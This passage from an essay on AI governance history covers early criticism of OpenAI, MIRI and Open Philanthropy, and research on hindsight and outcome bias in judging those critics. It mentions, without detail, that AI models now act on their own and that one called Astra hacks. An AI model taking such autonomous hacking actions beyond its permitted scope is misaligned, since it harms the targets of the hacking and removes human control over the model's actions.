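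Some people in AI safety still think the welcome was deserved. Replying to Yudkowsky's account, one commenter said that ten years earlier they had expected general AI to come from finance, or from companies with no interest in the risks, so having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was a clear improvement. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a safety researcher argued that OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, which let society discuss AI in concrete terms. The researcher also thought OpenAI had mostly done what it said it would.

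### The quarrel of October 2021

Yudkowsky's tweet started arguments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, people first disagreed about whether to have the discussion at all. One thought it would have no effect on OpenAI and might start a culture war. Another had once half-believed that some benevolent group was privately working out which conversations were useful, but no longer did. This participant added that a comment thread, unlike private conversations, leaves a memory that people in different organizations can share.

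Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years agreed that the discussion should be public and wrote that the subject had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times". They saw newer colleagues suffering in the same way.

OpenAI's main critic in the thread argued that it had encouraged people to think every lab should publish its research and models, so the leading labs would feel pressure to share near the critical moment, when they ought to be careful. So far this has not happened, since those labs now keep their best work to themselves. Writing six years after OpenAI's launch, the critic added that "various people" had called openness a terrible idea at the time, but named only Alexander and could not remember the title of his essay.

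The defenders made some good points. One doubted that AI developers would have cooperated much if OpenAI had never existed. Another asked whether GPT-3 had really escalated the competition more than AlphaGo did in 2016, and the critic conceded that a race might have been inevitable. A third argued that publishing makes a race less intense, because a lab that can see what its rivals are doing, and knows it can catch up within weeks, can risk stopping to work on alignment. Inspections had played a similar role in nuclear arms treaties. The critic answered that the leading labs could share information with one another without making it public. Armstrong and colleagues' race model also counts against the third defender's argument, because teams in the model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

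Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why readers were not "freaking out" about OpenAI. Most of its best-known safety researchers had left earlier that year, yet a popular careers site for effective altruists still advertised its jobs. The questioner listed things a frightened person might do, such as asking Microsoft's staff to organize against funding the lab, and asked why nobody was doing them. One respondent thought such posts made OpenAI and Musk less likely to cooperate with the safety community, and suggested it would be easy to ask the researchers who had left.

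A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 said that people with inside experience and a negative impression "feel both constrained and conflicted" about saying so publicly. The questioner spent about an hour looking for contact details, found five addresses and wrote to all of them. The researcher thought further statements were unlikely, at least for the time being. One remark from an insider who now worked for a competitor cannot establish how many colleagues had doubts or whether those doubts were sound. But it does mean that readers in 2021 should not have taken former staff's silence for approval.

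Funders had also heard the charge. The questioner quoted Alexander Berger, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, who had recently described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' worries about AI had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up progress. Berger did not endorse this view, but said he had not seen the community grapple with it much.

### Two funders who doubted MIRI

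Five years before he joined OpenAI's board, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which soon renamed itself MIRI. He had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he objected to the institute's strategic bet, which was to work out in advance, by rigorous theory, what goals a superintelligent AI must have to be "Friendly".

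He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute built such an AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Nobody has tried this, so the prediction remains untested.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Karnofsky called Google Maps a tool because it calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, since almost all software was. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not bother with the institute's theory either.

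Karnofsky was correct that programmers can separate calculating from acting. He took comfort in this, and for a while he looked right, because chatbots mostly answered questions. But combining the two is just as easy, and customers will pay for the result. Developers later let the same kinds of models act on their own, as Astra does when it hacks.

His other prediction at over 90 percent confidence was that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. The terms have nearly vanished, but AI companies employ whole teams to work on the worry behind them, now called alignment, so on a natural reading he was wrong. He did better with a passing remark that programmers could only judge a program like Siri by how helpful it was, so some friendliness might be built in as a matter of course. Training chatbots on human feedback has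 since had roughly that effect, though imperfectly.

The institute listened to Karnofsky's complaints, at least those about how it was run. One concerned the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser, then in charge, read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that Karnofsky's points were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional, and records a shift from public outreach to mathematical research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about that research.

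Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out the reservations in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). MIRI wanted a complete, principled account of how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. One problem it worked on was how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out, such as whether a very large number is prime. MIRI argued that without such an account, people would make many mistakes in designing an advanced AI, and that even small ones could be catastrophic.

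Dewey attached numbers to his doubts:

- He gave about 25 percent to the possibility that MIRI's results would apply to early advanced AI at all.
- If the research matured and hardly anyone did other alignment work, he put the chance that it would significantly help at 20 percent.
- Allowing for other alignment work, he lowered this to 10 percent.
- He was about 75 percent confident that a different approach, training AI to reason from human examples and feedback, was more promising.

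He found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to design or repair a real AI. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic either, and he gave most weight to the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The advisers may have been right about MIRI, but they were hardly neutral, since they included Amodei and Christiano of OpenAI, and the rival approach was largely Christiano's.

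Soares answered that early design choices can cause problems for decades. In the early 1970s, the creators of the programming language C chose a slightly careless way of marking where a piece of text ends, and attackers still exploit the resulting weaknesses. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his ideas were more concrete and so easier to criticize, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted Krakovna, who argued for a portfolio of approaches in which MIRI's research was useful because nobody else was exploring its assumptions.

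Dewey's judgement has held up fairly well. The advanced AI of 2026 grew out of the machine learning of 2017, and developers train it on human feedback, but this has not given anyone the confidence in its safety that he hoped for. When somebody asked Yudkowsky in September 2021 what alignment researchers should work on, the first answer that came to his mind was "I don't know". In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still counted MIRI's approach among the most controversial in the field.

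This success is weak evidence of Dewey's foresight. He had given MIRI's approach a 90 percent chance of failing, while an optimist who thought it had even odds would have given 50 percent. If it has failed, the likelihood ratio in Dewey's favour is only 1.8. Despite his doubts, he wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, since others were unlikely to do the same work, and was ambivalent about paying for more. A few months later Open Philanthropy made its much larger grant to MIRI.

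### Grading Yudkowsky

Few people have tried to grade a critic's record as a whole. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, made a partial attempt in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which frightened many readers, and Garfinkel wanted them to give his estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time. His main examples were these:

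- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, debating the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that could rewrite itself, with little computing power. World output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.
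- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.
- In 2016 he relied on a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Later critics argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about this.

Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

The first two predictions failed. The third also looks poor, since Hanson had stressed computing power and data, and AI has needed huge amounts of both. But in the September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been. The two men disagreed about who was winning a single debate, so any score for a whole career would probably be disputed too.

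Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He put the chance that he would need to correct something at about 50 percent. In reflections posted after the discussion, he said he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that each stage of Yudkowsky's career rested on some dramatic and overconfident belief, and used the first cases that came to mind. He admitted that the post did not adequately support its main claim about deference, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence. He rejected youth as an excuse, arguing that few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it.

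An alignment researcher who downvoted the post replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. The researcher argued that people with clean records have mostly avoided large claims, and that hindsight makes it hard to see how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's position. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should defer to him about which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was 5 percent or 99 percent.

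A funder considering OpenAI in 2017 needed help noticing that a new lab might do harm, and then weighing the likelihood of that harm against what a board seat might achieve. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to have consulted him about possible harms, but a poor reason to have adopted his view of how that risk compared with the potential benefits of a board seat.

### What the record leaves out

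Nobody has checked the track records of Alexander, Hoffman or Lawrence even as far as Garfinkel checked Yudkowsky's, and anyone who tried would have patchy material. One person who pleaded early on with Anthropic not to release Claude later deleted most of the plea. Soares struck out a sentence when he changed his mind but left it legible, which few people do. Some of the best-informed criticism was never public. Dai complained in 2017 that people at MIRI had apparently examined Christiano's approach but not written down what they thought was wrong with it. Soares mentioned continuing private discussions between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and hoped that some of them would be made public later.

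Some of the public criticism is easier to find now than the rest. A search for early criticism of OpenAI leads quickly to Alexander's essay, because later writers link to it, and each new link makes it easier to find. Klein's questions and the 18 comments under Bubeck's post lack such links. Occasionally a popular text links to an obscure one, as Ngo's 2026 retrospective did with Dewey's post nine years after it appeared. But Ngo was looking for the community's mistakes, and a writer doing that has little reason to link to a warning that didn't come true.

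## How much does a critic who turned out right prove?

Anyone who rereads Alexander or Hoffman in 2026 already knows about ChatGPT, Anthropic and the close competition between AI companies. That knowledge can make the critics' warnings look wiser than they did at the time. It also led people to look for these particular critics, and simple arithmetic shows how much that selection matters.

### What an ending does to a reader

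In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar war, which the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and therefore false for three of them.

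*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of the original paper, reports that students who read a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, without its ending, gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning. Students who were told that the British had won put the chance at 57 percent, although the instructions asked them to judge from the passage. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among students given no ending. Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened thought it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

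Asking people to ignore the ending barely helped. In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had seen no ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. The third task resembles judging now what Open Philanthropy should have expected in 2017.

The ending also changed which facts readers thought were important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. On a seven-point scale of importance, readers given no ending rated this fact 4.3, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Readers of Hoffman's post can easily make the same mistake. Those who know about the race will focus on his two distrustful teams and skim his pages on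 wasted money and talent. If deep learning had stalled in 2018, readers would now consider his point about wasted money the major insight.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. Pinto (2024), the other failure, also studied depressive symptoms, so the two may come from a single project and deserve less weight than two separate failures.

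Some people can also disregard an outcome they already know. In a later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first gave it a probability of 59 percent. When they were then asked to judge as if they didn't know the outcome, they lowered their estimate to 49 percent, about the same as the overall estimate from people who hadn't been told it.

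Memory may be harder to correct. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found a similar shift in memory, even though its participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them. This is a good reason to prefer a dated document to Soares's or Yudkowsky's later account of what he thought in 2015, even an honest one.

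The average distortion in Fischhoff's experiments was modest. If a careful person in 2017 would have given a strategic bet a 30 percent chance of doing harm, an error of that size would make the chance look like about 40 percent now. That would not make a sensible grant look obviously foolish. But people who assign blame usually have to choose between guilty and not guilty, and a small error can change their verdict.

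### A flood in Duluth

American courts often judge negligence by a rule from Judge Learned Hand. Under this rule, skipping a precaution is negligent when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, times the loss the accident would cause, *L*. The court is supposed to use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat might jam under the bridge and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

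Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical testimony at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the first group, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the students at the trial held the city responsible for not hiring one.

The judge also warned half of the students at the trial about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference. 56 percent of the warned students found against the city, compared with 58 percent of the others.

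Many estimates were close to the 10 percent threshold. Fourteen students answered 5 percent and eleven answered 15, so a fairly small change in an estimate could reverse a verdict. The argument over whether the 2017 grant was "obviously bad" has the same problem, and nobody has agreed on a threshold for it.

The experiment is limited because the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and because a trial may encourage people to look for somebody to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also pointed out that the people at the meeting may have erred by underestimating a danger simply because it had not happened yet. A critic of the AI safety community could say the same of the funders. The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed, but it cannot by itself show which group judged the danger from the river correctly.

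### When a bad result is fair evidence

Even someone who gets the probability right can judge the decision unfairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they were told the odds in both versions.

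Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore showed each of 692 people only one version. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78 on average, and those that ended badly scored 0.68. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decisions that ended well higher, at 1.71 against 0.96.

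Most participants thought the outcome was relevant, and outside the laboratory they would often be right. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the physician knew, but when a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew of a risk or reasoned badly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, similarly argues that courts lack a systematic way to treat outcomes as evidence about earlier risks. Open Philanthropy saw much of OpenAI that outsiders could not, so outsiders may reasonably learn something from how the grant turned out.

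How much we can learn about a funder from a failed grant depends on how the grant failed. Suppose a good funder's long shots achieve nothing 90 percent of the time, and a bad funder's 98 percent of the time. Another grant that achieves nothing is then only weak evidence that the funder is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 1.09. But if a good funder's grants do serious harm 5 percent of the time and a bad funder's 20 percent, a harmful grant has a likelihood ratio of 4. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the grant made the race worse or merely failed to make it better, and people still dispute which it did.

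People can also learn from the outcome of one decision when making the next. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card gives some information about the rest. OpenAI's founders had only DeepMind to learn from, while anyone judging Anthropic in 2021 had also seen OpenAI sell its first product and withhold the GPT-3 model. So it is fair to expect more foresight from Anthropic's backers than from OpenAI's.

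### Forty guesses

These biases would affect even a reader who had picked an old essay at random. But people have picked Alexander's and Hoffman's essays because their warnings seemed to fit what happened.

Suppose 40 critics each make a different prediction about a new lab, such as that it will run out of money, that its founders will fall out, or that the government will take it over. If each prediction has an independent 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5 percent, and on average four will. A journalist who later looks for a critic who was right will therefore almost certainly find one, even if all 40 were guessing.

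The rest of a critic's record matters because luck is much less likely to explain several correct predictions than one. The chance that at least one of the 40 gets two out of two such predictions right by luck is about 33 percent, and for three out of three it is about 4 percent. Hardly any of the critics of these strategic bets have made three specific, checkable predictions, and those who have made many, such as Yudkowsky, have been right on some and wrong on others.

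The 40 predictions in the example are all different. In reality, critics read one another, so their predictions tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one is right by luck. But real discussions contain far more than 40 guesses. Alexander's essay alone drew almost 800 comments.

### What an objection is worth

A funder who hears an objection before making a grant wants to know how much the objection should change the odds of success. That depends on how often critics also attack bets that succeed.

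Suppose 30 of 100 strategic bets will fail. If critics attack 80 percent of the failures and 60 percent of the successes, they attack 24 bets that fail and 42 that succeed. A bet they attack then has a 36 percent chance of failing (24 in 66), compared with 30 percent for all bets. If they instead attack only 10 percent of the successes, they attack just 7 bets that succeed, and the chance that an attacked bet fails is 77 percent (24 in 31).

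| Share of failures that critics attack | Share of successes that critics attack | Chance of failure after an objection | Chance of failure if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 8% | 1% | 77% | 28% |
| 8% | 6% | 36% | 30% |

In the last two rows, critics are ten times less likely to speak, to represent a community like the one Ngo remembers, where people were afraid to offend the AI companies. An objection is just as much evidence as before, because fear has silenced good and bad objections in equal proportion. Rare warnings are more informative only if fear mostly silences people with weak objections, while those who are very sure speak anyway. That is plausible, but the reverse could easily be true, since the best-informed critics often worked at the companies and had the most to lose. A funder who hears no objection can be fairly confident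 if critics are bold and discerning, but in a frightened community the silence is almost no evidence.

Nobody knows which row of the table fits the AI safety community. Finding out would require a list of its failed bets and the objections to each for the first column, and the same for its successes for the second. People who collect old objections have had little reason to look for objections to bets that succeeded.

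### People who call the big surprises

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found that people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall. They derived this result from a formal model, then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of professional economic forecasters.

The explanation is that careful forecasters seldom predict extreme outcomes, because these are rare and a careful person needs strong evidence to expect one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, says that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict them. So when an extreme outcome does happen, these forecasters are over-represented among those who predicted it.

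Suppose a profession has 90 cautious forecasters and 10 excitable ones, and that each cautious forecaster has a 5 percent chance of predicting a crash and each excitable one a 30 percent chance. If the economy crashes, on average 4.5 cautious forecasters and 3 excitable ones will have predicted it. Excitable forecasters would then make up about 40 percent of those who seemed to foresee the crash, though they are 10 percent of the profession.

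Sung Won Sohn was one of the few economists in a newspaper's surveys who predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two previous rounds.

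A writer for the markets blog Daily Speculations objected that the newspaper data covered only about three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and wondered why the study had not used more. This is a reasonable complaint about the surveys, but it does not apply to the laboratory experiments or the model.

The finding applies less clearly to OpenAI's critics. Economists give the Wall Street Journal numerical forecasts every few months, so anyone can rank them, but the critics made few forecasts of that kind. Hoffman thought the race was the less likely danger, and Alexander's boldest forecast, the hard takeoff, has not come true so far. The finding applies more directly to anyone who confidently predicted in 2015 that language models would be proving famous theorems within eleven years. They deserve credit for that prediction, but a funder would still want to see their other predictions before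 taking their advice. Someone could also be poor at ordinary forecasts but good at spotting disasters, and an average over all their forecasts could hide that skill, but one correct prediction is not enough to distinguish it from excitability.

### Warnings among other warnings

Decision-makers see the true warning together with all the false ones. Roberta Wohlstetter made this point about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. Before the attack, the signs of it were mixed with many others that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing, and each could be read in several ways. Investigators could later pick out the relevant signs and ask how anyone had missed them. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", because by then everyone knows which disaster it pointed to.

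Fischhoff based his experiments partly on Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he writes that she showed how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that had been "buried in noise". She concluded that no method would provide certainty, so plans had to work without it.

Her account fits the race objection fairly well. A funder reading about OpenAI in 2017 would have found people worried about a single winner, a race, secret government projects and careless amateurs, along with many who thought the whole subject absurd. Hoffman's post was one opinion among these, and it appeared after the grant was announced.

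Noise is a weaker excuse for ignoring the objection to openness. Kimmel had to assemble a picture from fragments, but Alexander wrote out the whole argument, and it reached both the founders and Open Philanthropy.

### Who predicted the financial crisis?

Economists had a similar quarrel after 2008, when many officials said that nobody had foreseen the financial crisis. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, set out to find people who had. Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, knew about the problem of the stopped clock, which is right twice a day. With enough commentators, he wrote, somebody will have predicted anything. He therefore admitted analysts only if they met four conditions:

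- They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
- They went beyond a fall in house prices and explained how it would lead to a recession.
- They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people passed. Bezemer then argued that lucky guessers would have had many different reasons, whereas these twelve had similar ones. They distinguished financial wealth from real assets, worried about the debt behind rising house prices, and traced how money moved between households, firms and banks. Official forecasters mostly used models that left these things out.

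This method is better than quoting a single successful forecaster, and some of the twelve did well. The British commentator Fred Harrison wrote in 2005 that the property market would reach its next tipping point at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, and British house prices began to fall in November 2007.

But the conditions are easier to meet than they look. Dean Baker predicted that the American economy would shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007. It grew by 2 percent, but Bezemer called the forecast "only slightly premature" because a recession officially began that December. The Danish economist Jakob Brøchner Madsen had been warning since 2003 of the worst recession since the Second World War. Bezemer justified including Steve Keen, an Australian, by citing official forecasts that Australia's economy would shrink in 2009. It grew, and Australia avoided a recession, by the usual definition, during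 the crisis.

A reader of EconoSpeak (2009), an economics blog, repeated a joke that the Austrian school, to which two of the twelve belonged, had predicted seven of the last four recessions. Scientific American quotes an earlier version from 1966, in which the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five. The reply on the blog accepted that one of those two members, the investor Peter Schiff, had forecast doom for a long time without it coming. WBAA (2012), an American radio station, noted that after the crash it became popular to search the past for gloomy forecasts that had come true, and that many of the successful forecasters then predicted that the economy would worsen or stall.

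Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) complained that when Bezemer summarized his findings, the work he cited by Keen dated from after the crash. Keen answered in Fabius Maximus' *More debate about who predicted the Great Recession, and lessons learned* (2014) that journals take so long to publish that they are the wrong place to look. He has a point, and Bezemer's longer paper does quote a warning Keen published in December 2006. But that paper also relies on Keen's recollection, from 2008, that he had realized in December 2005 that a crisis was coming.

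Others who looked for people who had predicted the crisis chose different names. Levy Institute's *Who are these guys?* compares a journalist's list of five with the three winners of an award for economists who had warned of the crisis. Only Nouriel Roubini is in both groups. The journalist's list includes Raghuram Rajan, who explained in 2005 how perverse incentives were making deregulated financial markets dangerous. Bezemer left Rajan out because he had not said when trouble might come.

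Bezemer applied all four conditions only to people who had already turned out right, which is the largest gap in his test. He did not count analysts who watched debt in the same way but predicted crises that never happened or saw nothing wrong. Without them, we cannot tell from his list how often this kind of reasoning works. One of the twelve, Michael Hudson, also had a connection to the study, since Bezemer thanked him for conversations that had helped the paper.

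By Bezemer's rules, neither Alexander nor Hoffman predicted the AI race. Both explained their reasoning in public and traced the consequences, but neither gave a date. Bostrom's paper on openness falls short for the same reason as Rajan's. These rules seem too strict. A funder deciding whether to support a new lab mainly needs to know what the lab might set off, and Rajan's explanation would have been useful to a bank regulator in 2005 even without a date. But a warning without a date is harder to refute, so the rest of it has to be more specific.

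### What luck explains less well

Selection weakens the evidence from a bare prediction more than from one with a detailed argument behind it, because a guesser has to be lucky about the details too. If a guesser has a 10 percent chance of naming the right result and, having done so, a 20 percent chance of also naming the right cause, the chance of both is 2 percent. Among 40 such guessers, we would expect four to name the right result but fewer than one to name the right cause as well, though there is still a 55 percent chance that at least one does both. Naming the right cause therefore strengthens a critic's case considerably but doesn't settle it. This helps Hoffman more than Alexander, since a strong second lab did become a rival, while the careless amateur with a superintelligence has not appeared.

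An argument can be good or bad regardless of who made it and what happened next. Anyone can check the algebra in the 2013 race model, and its correctness doesn't depend on luck. But hindsight can distort the judgement that the model's assumptions fitted the world of 2017, when Hoffman's readers disagreed about how many competitors there were.

Agreement between several critics is strong evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose a bet has a 30 percent chance of failing, and each critic is twice as likely to object if the bet will fail as if it will succeed. One objection raises the chance of failure to 46 percent, and three independent ones raise it to 77 percent. If the second and third critics merely read the first and agreed, the chance stays at 46 percent. The best-known critics of OpenAI were somewhere between these two cases. Alexander took much of his picture of the danger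 from Bostrom's 2014 book, and Hoffman cited Alexander. Lawrence, the professor who compared data to the ingredients of a cake, was clearly independent of them, but he was worried about something else.

The most telling evidence is an objection that persuaded the people it was aimed at. When Sutskever accepted part of Alexander's case in January 2016, he had good reason to want Alexander to be wrong. He also did not know how OpenAI would turn out, just as Fischhoff's first group did not know the outcome they were judging, so hindsight cannot explain his answer.

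Even this evidence is somewhat selective, because his email became a trial exhibit, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side. Nobody has produced a comparable document about the race. The closest is Christiano's reply to Hoffman, which conceded only a little. OpenAI largely acted on the objection that the founders accepted, but they were much less persuaded by the one that now looks more important, if they ever read it.

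### A fairer test

In a better study, the researcher would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. The researcher could take every AI safety grant above a certain size that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2022, add the new labs founded in those years, and collect all dated public comments from the three months after each announcement. The list should include bets generally thought to have gone well. The researcher would publish the rules before starting, as Aiyer and colleagues did for their replication, so that nobody could later drop an awkward critic. The researcher should also read forum archives in date order instead of searching them for famous essays. Even then, the study could measure only the value of public objections.

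The grading should keep predictions apart from outcomes for as long as possible. One person could extract the predictions and remove the critics' names, while a second, who has not seen the predictions, records what happened to each bet. A third would match the two using rules fixed in advance. This would make it harder to favor a famous critic or to excuse a failed forecast by calling it premature.

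Judging whether an argument was convincing at the time is more difficult, because the judges must not know the outcome. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide whether a precaution was reasonable before they hear about the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but jurors would probably guess that something had gone wrong because there was a trial. Similarly, everybody who could judge an essay about OpenAI knows what happened to the company. The method could work for obscure grants, and a researcher could also copy Fischhoff and tell some of the judges a false outcome.

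When the outcome can't be hidden from judges, they could at least write down how things might have gone differently. The warning in the Duluth trial only asked students to imagine this. Earlier experiments that did reduce hindsight bias had people give reasons why something else could have happened. For OpenAI, a judge might write that GPT-3 could have been a commercial failure, that Google could have released a chatbot first, or that the board's dismissal of Altman could have lasted.

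Language models offer another way to judge a critic's argument without hindsight. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 2015 would not be enough, because that would repeat Fischhoff's second experiment with a model in place of the students. Researchers would have to train the model only on text written before OpenAI's launch. They could ask it how likely the new lab was to start a race, then give it Alexander's essay and ask again. The change in its answer would roughly measure how much the essay should have changed the mind of a reader at the time.

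Later knowledge can leak into such a model in several ways. A web page may keep its original date after its text is edited. OpenAI's launch statement, Alexander's essay and Soares's welcome all changed after publication, and a model trained on today's copies would learn from the edits. If the developers use examples written in 2026 to teach the model to answer questions, those examples may also contain hints. The questions themselves may give hints too, since nobody would ask about one of the thousands of non-profits founded in 2015 unless it had become important. To hide that hint, researchers could also ask about labs and companies that never became important.

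Researchers would also need to test the model's competence. If it is too weak to follow an argument about takeoff speeds, its failure to be persuaded by Alexander is not evidence against his argument. They could check its forecasts on several hundred other questions from 2016 to 2020, including many about things that did not happen. They should also ask about events that surprised nearly everyone. If a model supposedly trained on nothing written after November 2015 is certain that Donald Trump will win the 2016 election, its training data includes later text.

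## Would the warnings have justified a different decision?

Someone who thinks OpenAI's founders could have foreseen a race may still think they were right to start the lab. Whether they were right depends on what would have happened without it, and the founders were unusually frank in their private emails about what they expected.

### Why the founders thought they had to act

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman argued that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, hold the technology for the world through some kind of non-profit, and support all regulation.

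A month later he suggested that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. He also had a letter about regulation, but wanted to hold it until the lab was running.

In his email, Altman moves quickly from claiming that nobody can stop AI to concluding that his own group should build it first. He considers stopping AI but not slowing it down. Even if nobody could stop AI for good, people might have delayed it, which would have been valuable if alignment research needed the time.

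Musk was more worried about who would win. In February 2016 he thought the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Although overestimating competitors is a sensible habit for a car company, it gives everyone in a race to build something dangerous a reason to hurry.

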